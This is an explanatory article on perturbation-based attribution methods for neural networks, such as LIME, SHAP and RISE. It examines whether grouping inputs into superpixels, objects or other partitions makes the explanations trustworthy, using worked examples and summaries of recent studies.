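# Can explanations of neural networks built on groups of inputs be trusted?

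## How a network's output is attributed to groups of inputs

Attribution methods explain one output of a trained neural network by giving each part of the input a score for how much it contributed. For an image classifier, the explanation is usually the image with some regions highlighted, and for a text classifier, the text with some words coloured. Many of these methods need no access to the network's internals. They hide parts of the input at random, run the network on what remains, and compute the scores from how the output changes. The best known is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which more than 21,000 papers had cited by January 2025, according to *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025).

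The smallest pieces of an input, its *units*, are pixels in an image and tokens (words or fragments of words) in a text. These methods usually score *groups* of units rather than single units. A person or an algorithm picks the groups before the network processes any altered inputs, so a score might describe the network or might mostly describe the groups.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* and used it to explain how Google's Inception network classified a photograph with an acoustic guitar in it. The network's top answer was "electric guitar", with a probability of 0.32. LIME highlighted the fretboard, and Ribeiro and colleagues took this as a sign that the mistake was reasonable, since both kinds of guitar have a fretboard. But LIME could only highlight whole *superpixels*, patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colour, and a segmentation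 algorithm had drawn their outlines without any reference to the network. LIME therefore could not have isolated a cue much smaller than a patch, or one spread thinly over many patches.

In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) give an example of this problem. They trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network that is small compared with current large models, to sort scanned documents into 16 categories such as invoices and forms. Many of the scans carry a printed identification code that happens to give the category away. Telnoff and colleagues explained the network's outputs on 60 documents using two kinds of group: superpixels from SLIC, a common segmentation algorithm, and boxes that text-recognition software had drawn around each piece of text. With the boxes, the code ranked as the most important region in 15 documents. With SLIC, it reached the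 top five in only 5 of those 15, and its average rank in the other ten was about 39. A person checking the network with superpixels would probably have missed its reliance on the code.

The rankings alone do not show which explanation was right. Earlier work cited by Telnoff and colleagues favours the boxes, because it found that classifiers trained on this collection lose a good deal of accuracy when the codes are obscured. The study covers only sixty documents and one network, but that is enough to show that the problem occurs in practice.

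### The five steps and the choice in each

*Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (Pihlgren and Främling, 2024) divides the procedure into five steps: segmenting, sampling, perturbing, predicting and attributing. Each step involves a choice that the finished picture does not show.

Attributing an output to groups of inputs requires dividing the input into groups. These usually form a *partition*, in which every unit belongs to exactly one group. Images are commonly divided into superpixels or a rectangular grid, and text into words, sentences or passages. This step involves choosing how many groups to use and where their boundaries go.

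There are three reasons to score groups of pixels rather than single pixels. First, hiding a single pixel rarely changes the output. As Pihlgren and Främling put it, the information in an image mostly lies in relationships between many pixels. Second, each extra unit doubles the number of ways to hide some units and show the rest. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 2 to the power of 50,176 such combinations. Dividing it into 49 groups reduces this to about 563 trillion, which is still far too many to try but few enough that a random sample of several thousand is informative. Third, a reader can take in ten highlighted regions but not fifty thousand weights.

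Attributing an output to groups of inputs has limitations, and Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out one of them early on. If a network labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", a list of present and absent superpixels cannot explain the label, because the tone is not located in any one superpixel.

**Drawing the masks.** A *mask* is a list with one entry per group, 0 if the group is hidden and 1 if it is visible. The method's user chooses how many masks to draw and their *sampling distribution*, which gives the probability of drawing each possible mask. Telnoff and colleagues tossed a fair coin for each group. The original LIME first picks at random how many groups to keep and then which ones. Other schemes hide one group at a time, or all groups but one.

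Hiding a group of inputs from an image network means filling the gap with something, because the network expects a full image. The *removal method* is the choice of filling, which can be black, grey, the average colour, a blur, or new content that another program paints in. For text, one can delete the word or replace it with a placeholder. Whichever method is used, the resulting input tends to be unlike anything in the training data.

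The user queries the network with every masked input and decides which number to record. Ribeiro and colleagues recorded the probability of one category at a time, so the guitar photograph yielded three separate explanations, for electric guitar, acoustic guitar and Labrador. Querying takes most of the computing time. Pihlgren and Främling used 4,000 to 8,000 queries per image in their largest setting.

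The last step uses the list of masks and outputs to compute one score per group, called the *attribution*. Most papers introduce their new ideas in this step, but the later arguments need only three formulas.

### Three formulas for the score

Let there be $d$ groups, and let $v(S)$ be the network's output when exactly the groups in the set $S$ are visible. A mask $z$ represents $S$, with $z_i = 1$ if group $i$ is in $S$ and $z_i = 0$ otherwise.

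LIME fits a *surrogate*, a simple model that imitates the network on the masked inputs. The surrogate is a weighted sum, and LIME picks the weights that make its errors over the $N$ sampled masks as small as possible:

$$\min_{w_0,\dots,w_d}\ \sum_{k=1}^{N}\pi(z^{(k)})\Big(v(S_k)-w_0-\sum_{i=1}^{d}w_i\,z_i^{(k)}\Big)^2,\qquad \pi(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(\mathbf{1},z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The attribution of group $i$ is the fitted weight $w_i$. The factor $\pi$ makes masks close to the full input count for more. If $D$ is the straight-line distance between masks, $D^2$ is the number of hidden groups, and each further hidden group shrinks a mask's influence by the same factor. The user chooses the width $\sigma$, which sets this factor. Ribeiro and colleagues also capped the number of non-zero weights, at ten for the guitar photograph, to keep the explanation readable.

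The second formula comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1951 as a way of dividing a team's winnings among its members. Reveal the groups one after another in some order and note how much the output rises when group $i$ appears. The average of that rise over all possible orders is the group's *Shapley value*:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

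Here $N$ is the set of all groups, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the groups in $S$ come before $i$. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought the idea to networks under the name SHAP. They proved that LIME's weighted fit yields exactly these values if one drops the cap on weights and replaces $\pi$ with

$$\pi(S)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

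This factor is largest for masks that show nearly everything or nearly nothing. It is infinite for masks that show everything or nothing, which forces the scores to add up to the output on the full input minus the output with everything hidden.

Lundberg and Lee also showed that Shapley values are the only additive scores of this kind that meet three conditions. The scores must add up to the output, and a missing group must get zero. If a network changes so that a group's added contribution never falls, whichever other groups are visible, the group's score must not fall either. The result singles out one explanation only once the groups and the removal method are fixed, and it doesn't show how to choose them. People sometimes overlook this and cite it as if it singled out the one correct explanation.

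RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation), from Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, uses the simplest formula. The score of a group is the average output over the masks that show it:

$$s_i=\mathbb{E}\big[v(S)\mid i\in S\big]\approx\frac{1}{Np}\sum_{k=1}^{N}z_i^{(k)}\,v(S_k)$$

where $p$ is the chance that a mask shows any given group. Since nothing gets subtracted, a RISE score is a level of output rather than a contribution. Under independent masks, a group with no effect whatever still scores the average output, so only comparisons between groups mean anything.

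Petsiuk and colleagues criticized LIME because superpixels "may not capture correct regions", and they wanted a score for every pixel. Their own masks still start as a coarse grid. They enlarge each small mask until it covers the image, smooth its edges so that pixels fade out gradually, and shift it by a random amount. A pixel's score therefore combines the results for the grid cells that covered it. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) confirms that, without the smoothing, the method reduces exactly to the average above.

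### A four-unit example

Suppose an input has four units, a, b, c and d, and each forms its own group. The output starts at 0, increases by 12 if a, b and c are all visible, and increases by 5 if d is visible. The full input gives 17, d alone gives 5, and a and b together give 0.

Unit d adds 5 whenever it appears, so its Shapley value is 5. Unit a adds 12 if b and c are already visible, and nothing if either is missing. It comes after both b and c in 8 of the 24 possible orders, so its value is 12 × 8/24 = 4. The same reasoning gives b and c a value of 4 each. The four values add up to 17, as they must.

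The 12 is an *interaction*, a part of the output that depends on several units together and has no natural division among them. The Shapley value splits it evenly, which is a fair way to share a prize but loses the information that the effect is joint. A different network that added 4 for each of a, b and c and 5 for d would receive the same scores. But hiding a from the full input would lower the first network's output by 12 and the second's by 4. Regrouping the units would also change the scores.

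The other two formulas give different scores when each of the 16 masks is used once with equal weight. The linear fit gives 3 to each of a, b and c and 5 to d, with a constant $w_0$ of −3. RISE gives 5.5 to each of a, b and c and 6.5 to d. All three methods rank d first, although a, b and c jointly account for most of the output.

### Faithfulness, stability and local fidelity

There are at least three things one might want from such scores, and papers on the subject do not always keep them apart.

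*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the network actually uses. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) defines faithfulness measures similarly. Whether an explanation can be trusted depends on its faithfulness, which nobody can observe directly because the explanation is itself meant to show what the network uses.

*Stability* is how closely explanations agree across repeated runs on the same network and input. Explanations can differ because each run draws different masks. Telnoff and colleagues measure stability by running LIME several times, ranking the groups by score in each run, and averaging the correlation between the rankings. A value of 1 means perfect agreement.

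*Local fidelity* is how well the surrogate reproduces the network's outputs on the masked inputs. The usual measure is R squared, the share of the variation in those outputs that the surrogate accounts for. Knab and colleagues rightly list poor fidelity and poor stability as separate problems of LIME, though the two often occur together.

Stability is the easiest of the three to measure and the easiest to mistake for the others. A procedure that always gave the centre of the image the top score would be perfectly stable but reveal nothing about the network. The linear fit in the four-unit example is also perfectly stable, because it uses all 16 masks and so returns 3, 3, 3 and 5 on every run. Yet its R squared is only 0.59. It predicts 11 for the full input, where the network gives 17. Its coefficient for a is 3, but hiding a from the full input lowers the network's output by 12.

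The results were similar in the document study. When Telnoff and colleagues used the text boxes plus one group for the rest of the page, agreement between runs was 0.875, better than SLIC's 0.792, and R squared was 0.571, the highest of all their groupings. But when they restored the groups in order of importance, the network's probability for the category averaged only 0.179, against 0.764 for the boxes alone. Some of this gap may come from the test rather than the explanation. If the white page stayed visible throughout the boxes-only runs, as their set-up suggests, the two tests started from quite different blank pages. Even so, agreement and R squared alone would not have revealed a problem.

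### Insertion, deletion and SRG

That restoring test is one of two that Petsiuk and colleagues proposed for RISE, and most of the field now uses some version of them. The *deletion* test hides the input piece by piece, starting with the most important, and averages the output along the way. If the ranking is good, the output should collapse early, so a lower score is better. The *insertion* test starts from a fully hidden input and restores the most important pieces first. The output should then recover early, so a higher score is better.

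Hiding the least important parts first produces the same partly hidden inputs as insertion, in reverse order, if both use the same removal method. *Symmetric relevance gain* (SRG) is the average output when the least important parts are hidden first minus the average when the most important are hidden first, so it equals insertion minus deletion.

In the four-unit example, the Shapley ranking puts d first and leaves a, b and c tied. Hiding units from the top of the ranking down gives outputs of 17, 12, 0, 0 and 0, an average of 5.8. Hiding them from the bottom up gives 17, 5, 5, 5 and 0, an average of 6.4. The SRG is the difference, 0.6. The order a, d, b, c contradicts the Shapley values but has a higher SRG of 1.0, because hiding a first removes the whole 12 in one step. A higher SRG therefore does not mean that the scores are closer to the Shapley values, which measure something different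 about the network.

All of these tests hide parts of the input, so they require choosing a removal method, just like the explanations they are supposed to judge. Pihlgren and Främling prefer SRG because insertion or deletion alone can rank explanations differently when the content that fills the hidden parts changes, and subtracting one score from the other should cancel some of that effect. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) compared 12 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 variant with 10 different fillings, and the SRG ranking of the methods still changed with the filling, so the subtraction may not cancel enough of the effect.

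## The view that meaningful groups make explanations trustworthy

In the document study, explanations based on boxes drawn around the text showed that a network relied on printed codes, while those based on superpixels mostly did not. This may suggest that superpixels are bad groups. If the groups followed objects in a photograph, organs in a scan or phrases in a text, each score would be about something a person can recognize and check. Several research teams have tried to fix LIME by using groups like these.

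### The case for grouping by meaning

People think about dogs, guitars and tumours, not about patches of similar colour. A reader can't agree or disagree with a highlighted patch that covers half of a dog's ear and a strip of the sofa behind it. But a pathologist who learns that a classifier relied on the nuclei of tumour cells can compare that with medical knowledge of tumours.

Hiding a whole object also has an effect that is easier to interpret than hiding a fragment. If a network can recognize a dog from either its head or its legs, its output may barely change when only one of them is hidden. Each fragment then gets a low score, even if the dog accounts for nearly all of the output.

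The four-unit example shows how much the right group can help. Suppose a, b and c are parts of one object and form a single group. The output now rises by 12 when the object is visible and by 5 when d is visible, with no interaction between them. The Shapley formula and the linear fit both give scores of 12 and 5. R squared rises from 0.59 to 1, and hiding the object lowers the output by exactly its score.

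Merging the units also cuts the number of possible masks from 16 to 4. This matters most when each query takes a lot of computation, as it does for three-dimensional scans. In *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, Brioso, Sichili and colleagues (2026) estimated Shapley values for a network that outlines lymph nodes and the spleen in CT scans. They added masks until the scores settled, and chose 2,000 masks for several hundred small blocks and 1,000 for about nine whole organs. Nine groups have only 512 combinations, so a program could try every one and remove sampling error.

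### DSEG-LIME

Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024) applied the idea to photographs in *Beyond Pixels*. Their method, DSEG-LIME, replaces superpixels with regions from a segmentation foundation model, a large network trained on a huge collection of images to outline objects of any kind. They mainly used Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM). The steps after segmentation are the same as in ordinary LIME.

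SAM often returns overlapping regions, such as a car, its doors and its windshield. DSEG-LIME drops regions smaller than 500 pixels and arranges the others in a tree, where a region that lies mostly inside another becomes a child of that region. At depth one, LIME scores only the top-level regions, and any leftover pixels join the nearest region. At depth two, DSEG-LIME breaks the highest-scoring regions into their parts and runs LIME again. The user chooses the depth and how many regions to break up.

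For a photograph of a horse-zebra hybrid that the network labelled "zebra", depth one highlighted the whole animal. Depth two was much more useful because it highlighted the areas with zebra-like patterns.

Knab and colleagues tested the method on 100 images, mostly with EfficientNetB4, an image classifier that is small by current standards. They tuned four conventional segmentation algorithms to produce about as many regions as SAM. Each explanation consisted of up to three high-scoring regions. The table gives the results for unmodified LIME.

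| Groups | Images where hiding the explanation changed the answer | Images where the explanation alone preserved the answer | Average share of image highlighted | Average user rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM regions, depth one | 72 | 77 | 17% | 4.16 |
| SAM regions, depth two | 45 | 63 | 16% | not rated |
| SLIC | 39 | 74 | 15% | 3.01 |
| Quickshift | 33 | 68 | 12% | 1.99 |
| Felzenszwalb | 43 | 71 | 12% | 3.25 |
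| Watershed | 44 | 79 | 12% | 2.59 |

The first column of results is the most impressive, but it needs careful interpretation. The SAM explanations covered more of the image, and hiding more of an image is more likely to change the answer. Area can't fully explain the result, because going down to depth two barely reduced the area but cut the count from 72 to 45, about the same as Watershed's. Hiding the entire object seems to be what matters. But that will usually change the answer no matter which part of the object the network uses, so a high count is weak evidence that the network treats the object as a unit.

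Other results were mixed. When Knab and colleagues ran a version of the deletion test, unmodified LIME did worse with SAM regions than with SLIC regions (1.12 against 0.81), but three modified versions of LIME did better with SAM (0.44 to 0.50 against about 0.8). Stability hardly differed, with the weights having an average standard deviation across 16 runs of 0.010 with SAM and 0.011 to 0.012 with the other four. On another network, ResNet-101, SAM was the least stable of the five, by a small margin.

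For the user ratings, 87 people compared explanations of 20 images and gave the SAM version the top rating in 1,042 of 1,740 cases. But the instructions asked which pictures "best explain the concept" that the network had predicted. Someone who reads "airliner" and sees a clean outline of an airliner will probably rate it highly, whether the network relied on the fuselage or the sky. The ratings are good evidence that people find these explanations readable, but they have almost no bearing on faithfulness. Knab and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation users find intuitive may not match how the model works, which is why they ran the other tests.

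### Cell nuclei as groups

Medicine is a better setting for this view, because experts already agree on which parts of the image matter. In *Sharpening Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations for Histopathology*, Graziani, Palatnik de Sousa and colleagues (2021) trained Inception V3, an older image network, to detect tumour cells in small patches of microscope slides. They then ran LIME with each cell nucleus as a group. In the breast-tissue images used for their main tests, the nuclei already had outlines and type labels. They divided the background into nine squares, because a very large group can get a high score just because of its size. They compared this method with standard LIME, using superpixels from Quickshift.

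Graziani and colleagues repeated the explanations three times with different random seeds. The average correlation between rankings was 0.18 with nuclei and 0.015 with superpixels. The difference is statistically significant, but 0.18 is very low, and a pathologist who ran the method twice would see two quite different rankings. Agreement was better for the most important region, where the intraclass correlation (which is 1 when runs match perfectly) was 0.62 with nuclei and 0.38 with superpixels. They used only 200 masks per explanation, so more masks might have helped both methods.

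The study also included sanity checks. In one, the researchers added a constant to the input image and looked at cases where the prediction stayed the same. The nuclei rankings changed significantly less than the superpixel rankings. In another, they replaced the network's weights with random values, layer by layer. The correlation between the new and original rankings fell to about zero for both methods, as it should if the explanation depends on what the network has learned. But Graziani and colleagues expected both methods to pass, since scrambling the network also scrambles its outputs. It was also nearly impossible for standard LIME to fail this check, because its rankings had a correlation of only 0.015 between runs on the *same* network.

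A comparison with an untrained network is more informative. In the trained network, tumour nuclei had an average weight of 0.022, significantly higher than other types of nuclei, and the background squares averaged −0.018. In the untrained network, which had random parameters, the weights were almost zero. Both networks received the same groups, so the outlines alone cannot have produced the pattern. However, the weights of tumour nuclei had a standard deviation of 0.03, so many must have been near or below zero.

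Five experts also compared the explanations with those from standard LIME and a third method. Three found the nuclei version easiest to understand, and two said it increased their confidence in the model.

### When grouping dependent features restores stability

Grouping also has mathematical support, although it comes from work on tables of data rather than images. *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2021) was written at a financial company, and the law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Lenders retrain their models from time to time, and if a new model makes nearly the same predictions as the old one, the reasons it yields should not change completely. "Stability" here means that similar models yield similar reasons, not that repeated runs on one model agree.

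One of their examples uses a family of models with three input features:

$$f_\alpha(x)=(1+\alpha)\,x_1+(1-\alpha)\,x_2+x_3$$

Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ each equal a common quantity $Z$ plus a little noise, and all features average zero. Changing $\alpha$ then hardly changes the output on real data, because the terms with $\alpha$ add up to $\alpha(x_1-x_2)$, which is close to zero. Suppose also that the removal method replaces a hidden feature with values drawn from the data, ignoring the features that are still visible. The Shapley values are then $(1+\alpha)x_1$, $(1-\alpha)x_2$ and $x_3$. Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 changes the scores of the first two features from about $Z$ each to about $2Z$ and zero. Reducing the noise brings the models' outputs closer together, but the gap between their scores remains.

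If $x_1$ and $x_2$ form one group, the group's score is $(1+\alpha)x_1+(1-\alpha)x_2$. This is about $2Z$ for every $\alpha$, so grouping removes the instability.

Miroshnikov and colleagues prove more general versions of both points. Roughly speaking, there is no limit on how far single-feature scores can move for a given change in the model's outputs if some combinations of two features' values are vastly rarer than they would be if the features were independent. Group scores are stable under two conditions:

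- The groups are statistically independent of one another, however strongly the features inside each group depend on each other.
- The formula treats each group as a single player that is always hidden or shown as a whole. Computing single-feature scores and adding them up afterwards is not enough in general, though it works if the model's output is a sum of separate contributions from the groups.

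When groups are independent, the visible ones carry no information about the hidden ones. Replacement values for the hidden groups therefore have the same distribution whether or not the visible groups are taken into account when drawing them. Taking the visible groups into account always gives stable scores, so ignoring them also gives stable scores when the groups are independent.

The theory may apply only partly to objects in photographs. Its groups are based on statistical dependence, which Miroshnikov and colleagues measure directly, and not on human meaning. The two kinds of group may often be similar, since the pixels of one object plausibly vary together. But the theory also needs the groups to be independent of each other, and objects are not. Airliners appear with runways, and tumour nuclei appear near other tumour nuclei. LIME also usually fills hidden regions with a fixed colour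 instead of values from the data.

A deeper problem is that grouping makes the scores stable by hiding how the model uses each feature. The model with $\alpha=1$ ignores $x_2$, and the single-feature scores correctly show this, but a group score does not. Omitting this detail is desirable when the goal is to learn about the data or to give customers consistent reasons, but it removes information needed to understand what this particular model uses.

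### A tighter bound with fewer groups

Another argument concerns small changes to the input. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, studied how much scores can change when the input or the model changes slightly. They assume that a network's output moves by at most $L$ times the distance the input moves, and they show that with a fixed filling the same limit holds for every masked input. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest resulting change in any masked output. A Shapley value is a weighted average of differences between two outputs, so it can change by at most $2\varepsilon$. With $d$ scores, the overall change satisfies

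$$\lVert\phi-\phi'\rVert_2\le 2\sqrt{d}\,\varepsilon$$

If the scores are for groups, $d$ is the number of groups. Scoring 49 groups instead of the 50,176 pixels of a standard image lowers the bound from $448\varepsilon$ to $14\varepsilon$.

The limit on the total change is lower for groups than for pixels only because there are fewer scores to add up. The limit for each score is $2\varepsilon$ in both cases. Still, Shapley values must sum to the same total however many groups there are, so a typical group has a much larger score than a typical pixel, and a change of $2\varepsilon$ that would swamp a pixel's score might hardly matter for a group's. This holds equally for superpixels, grid squares and objects, so it is a reason to use few groups but not a reason to make them meaningful. Actual scores may also change by far less than $2\varepsilon$.

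### Does the network treat a meaningful group as one thing?

The view assumes that if people see a group of inputs as one thing, a score for that group describes the network well. This held in the four-unit example because the object happened to contain exactly the units that the network combined. If people instead see a and d as one object, and b and c as another, the Shapley formula and the linear fit both give 11 to the first object and 6 to the second. R squared is 0.81, well above the 0.59 for single units, and with only four masks to try, every run gives the same result. But these groups don't match the network's computation, which combines a with b and c and uses d separately. A grouping can therefore improve the fit, require less computation and give perfectly stable scores while hiding how the network works. Detecting this requires a separate measure of whether the network treats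 the group as one thing.

The CT study suggests that, in practice, the most readable groups aren't always the most faithful. Brioso and colleagues compared whole organs with regular blocks that ignored anatomy, and with blocks cut along organ boundaries. The regular blocks often scored best on tests like deletion and SRG. The groups that followed organs were easier for clinicians to interpret and especially good at showing what caused false positives. The comparison isn't conclusive, because it covered only eight test scans and because several hundred blocks allow a finer ranking than nine organs do. But if meaningful groups reliably made explanations more faithful, we would expect the organs to have scored better.

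The best defense of meaningful groups is the weaker claim that a score for an organ or an airliner can still correctly measure how the output changes when that thing is removed. This is often what a doctor or an engineer wants to know. Brioso and colleagues prefer groups that follow anatomy, while accepting that no partition perfectly matches a network's internal representation. Superpixels don't match it either, and they are harder to read. The comparison between trained and untrained networks also shows that scores for meaningful groups can reflect what a network has learned.

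I think this reply supports the claim that the output depends on the object, but not the stronger claim that the network recognized the object or used the features a person would use.

The hierarchy in DSEG-LIME lets a user who doubts that the model relies on "the whole animal" look at the animal's parts. But it divides only the regions that scored highly at first, and only along boundaries that SAM can find. In a photograph of a hermit crab on sand, SAM returned the whole image as a single region, so LIME had nothing to compare, while SLIC's superpixels still produced a usable explanation.

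## The view that every score depends on the chosen groups

The failed and usable explanations of the hermit crab photograph differed only in their groups. Some researchers see this as an extreme example of how every score depends on the chosen groups. In their view, a score describes a network together with a partition of its inputs into groups, so two partitions can give different scores that are both correct.

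Redrawing the groups around a group can change its score, even if the group itself keeps exactly the same pixels. Whether this happens depends on how the network combines the parts of its input.

### The output as a sum of interactions

Any network's outputs on masked inputs can be written as a sum of interactions. The interaction of a set $T$ of units is what remains of the output on $T$ after subtracting everything that smaller sets inside $T$ already account for:

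$$I(T)=\sum_{L\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|L|}\,v(L)$$

The interaction of a pair is the output with both units visible, minus the output with each one alone, plus the output with neither. For a single unit, the interaction is the change in output when only that unit is revealed. Adding the interactions of all the sets inside $S$ to the output on a fully hidden input gives exactly $v(S)$.

In the four-unit example, only two of the 15 non-empty sets of units have a nonzero interaction. The set of a, b and c has an interaction of 12, and d alone has one of 5.

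The Shapley value splits each interaction equally among its units. To see why, reveal the units in a random order. The amount $I(T)$ enters the output when the last unit of $T$ appears, so that unit gets all of it. Each unit of $T$ is equally likely to come last, which gives

$$\phi_i=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{I(T)}{|T|}$$

Now suppose that units appear in whole groups. The amount $I(T)$ enters when the last group containing any unit of $T$ appears. Each of those groups is equally likely to come last, no matter how many units of $T$ it holds. If $m(T)$ is the number of groups that $T$ touches, the score of a group $G$ is

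$$\phi_G=\sum_{T\cap G\neq\varnothing}\frac{I(T)}{m(T)}$$

The interactions belong to the network (with a given removal method), but the divisor belongs to the partition.

### Merging two of the four units

Suppose b and c form one group, while a and d remain on their own. The interaction of 12 is now split between two groups instead of three, so a and the merged group each get 6, while d still gets 5. Before the merge, a had 4 and d had 5, so a now ranks above d even though both are still on their own. The merged group's 6 is also less than the 8 that b and c had in total.

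The other two formulas from the four-unit example reverse the ranking as well, if every mask counts equally:

| Formula | a before | a after | d before | d after | b and c as one group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Linear fit | 3 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| RISE | 5.5 | 8.5 | 6.5 | 8 | 8.5 |

Both rankings are correct. With four separate units, a completes the set in a third of all orders. If b and c are always added together, a completes it in half of them. The second ranking seems better when b and c are fragments of one word, because the orders that separate them may be of no interest. That reason doesn't apply when b and c are different words.

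The shift can be much larger. If five of the ten units in an interaction are merged, their joint share drops from a half to a sixth, and the share of each other unit rises from a tenth to a sixth. In general, merging $k$ of the $t$ units in an interaction changes their joint share from $k/t$ to $1/(t-k+1)$, provided the other units stay separate. These shares are equal only if $k$ is 1 or $t$, so a merge changes scores when some interaction contains at least two of the merged units and at least one other unit.

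This matters for designs like the nine background squares in the tumour study. If an effect requires one nucleus and the whole background, the nucleus gets half of the effect when the background is one group, but a tenth when it is split into nine squares. The scores alone would not show whether the real network contains such an effect.

### Why the axioms do not pick a partition

Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness result holds only for fixed groups, so it doesn't rule out two correct answers from different groupings. In *Group Shapley Value and Counterfactual Simulations in a Structural Model*, Kwon, Lee and Pouliot (2024) study which groups of parameters account for the difference between, say, the Chinese and American versions of an economic model. They write a group's score as $\phi(M,\Pi)$ to show that it depends on both the group $M$ and the partition $\Pi$ it belongs to.

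Kwon and colleagues list four axioms for such scores:

- *Linearity*: the scores for the sum of two functions are the sums of the scores for each function.
- *Dummy*: a group that never changes the output gets zero.
- *Symmetry*: two groups that always have the same effect get the same score.
- *Efficiency*: the scores add up to the total change in output.

Only the group Shapley value satisfies all four axioms. But each axiom constrains scores only within a single partition. Four units can be partitioned in 15 ways and ten units in 115,975, and each partition has exactly one set of scores that satisfies the axioms.

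Oesterle, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Single-Feature Importance with ICECREAM*, show why it is hard to keep scores from depending on the chosen groups. Merging some inputs into a group leaves the total of all scores unchanged. If every score outside the group also stays the same, the group's score must equal the sum of its members' old scores, so computing it adds no information. Otherwise, some other input gets a new score even though its influence on the output hasn't changed. Oesterle and colleagues consider both outcomes undesirable.

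Their own method avoids the dilemma by dropping the requirement that scores add up. It scores each set of inputs by how far fixing that set's values goes towards making the observed outcome certain. In one example, a cloud service fails only when both of its two components have faults, which happens 10% of the time for one component and 80% for the other, taken separately. When the service fails, the rarer fault scores 0.9, the common one 0.1, and both together 1.0. When neither component has a fault, each scores 1.0, as does the pair, because one healthy component keeps the service running. These scores do not depend on a partition of the inputs. However, the method requires knowing how likely the various inputs are, which is hard for photographs, and searching through sets of inputs one by one.

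### Conflicts between a group and its members

Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2025) give the most detailed treatment in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*. They say that attributions *conflict* when a group's score under one partition differs from the sum of its units' scores under the finest partition. The attributions for b and c conflict by this definition, because 6 does not equal 8. Zheng and colleagues argue that researchers should accept such conflicts as a fact about networks, and they criticize earlier methods that add a penalty to reduce the difference.

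They work with two kinds of interaction. An AND interaction takes effect only when all of its units are visible, like the 12 in the four-unit example. In their example, "raining cats and dogs" means heavy rain only if every word is there. An OR interaction takes effect when at least one of its units is visible. In "This movie is boring and disappointing", either adjective alone may be enough to make the sentiment negative. They prove that the Shapley value splits both kinds equally among their units. For an OR interaction, the first unit to appear is credited with the whole effect, and each unit is equally likely to be first.

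They prove a similar result for the Banzhaf value, which averages a unit's added contribution over all sets of other units with equal weight. An interaction among $t$ units adds $I/2^{t-1}$ to each unit's Banzhaf value. In the four-unit example this gives 3, 3, 3 and 5, the same as the linear fit. Merging any two units gives a group whose Banzhaf value is the sum of theirs, so b and c together get 6, but merging them also raises the value of a from 3 to 6. When three units are merged, the group's value may no longer equal the sum. Here a, b and c together get 12 rather than 9.

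Zheng and colleagues then define a new score for a group $S$, which they call the coalition attribution:

$$\varphi(S)=\sum_{T\supseteq S}\frac{|S|}{|T|}\,I(T)$$

Here $I(T)$ is the sum of the AND and OR effects of $T$. Only interactions that contain the entire group count, and the group gets a share of each one's effect in proportion to the group's size. If "raining" consists of the tokens "rain" and "-ing", the phrase has five tokens and the group "raining" gets two fifths of the heavy-rain effect.

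Their main theorem concerns the gap between this score and the sum of the units' Shapley values:

$$\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i=\varphi(S)+\sum_{\substack{T\cap S\neq\varnothing\\ T\cap S\neq S}}\frac{|T\cap S|}{|T|}\,I(T)$$

The last sum runs over the interactions that contain some of the group's units but not all of them. If the network has no such interactions, the gap is zero and every unit's Shapley value is an equal share of the group's score. The theorem thus links the gap to the network's use of part of the group without the rest.

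### Measuring whether a network uses a group as a unit

Neither stable scores nor a good fit shows whether a network treats a group as one thing. Zheng and colleagues offer three measures that could. The simplest to interpret is

$$Q(S)=\frac{\sum_{T\supseteq S}\frac{|S|}{|T|}\big(|I_{\text{and}}(T)|+|I_{\text{or}}(T)|\big)}{\sum_{T\cap S\neq\varnothing}\frac{|T\cap S|}{|T|}\big(|I_{\text{and}}(T)|+|I_{\text{or}}(T)|\big)}$$

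This is the share of the group's total interaction strength that comes from interactions containing the whole group. It is 1 if the network always uses the group's units together and 0 if it never does. $R'$ is the same kind of share for a single unit in the group. $R$ also describes a single unit, but it sums positive and negative interactions before taking absolute values, so effects of opposite sign can cancel.

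For a test with known answers, Zheng and colleagues wrote 20 functions, each a weighted sum of products of inputs that were 0 or 1. Each product is an interaction by construction. They trained small networks to reproduce the functions and then computed the measures for groups of three types:

| Type of group | Average R | Average R′ | Average Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside some true interactions and never partly covered by one | 0.944 | 0.936 | 0.948 |
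| Inside some true interactions and partly covered by others | 0.471 | 0.608 | 0.590 |
| Only ever partly covered | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.013 |

The measures clearly recover the structure that the researchers put in. This tests the method on its easiest case, a network that consists of a few clean interactions.

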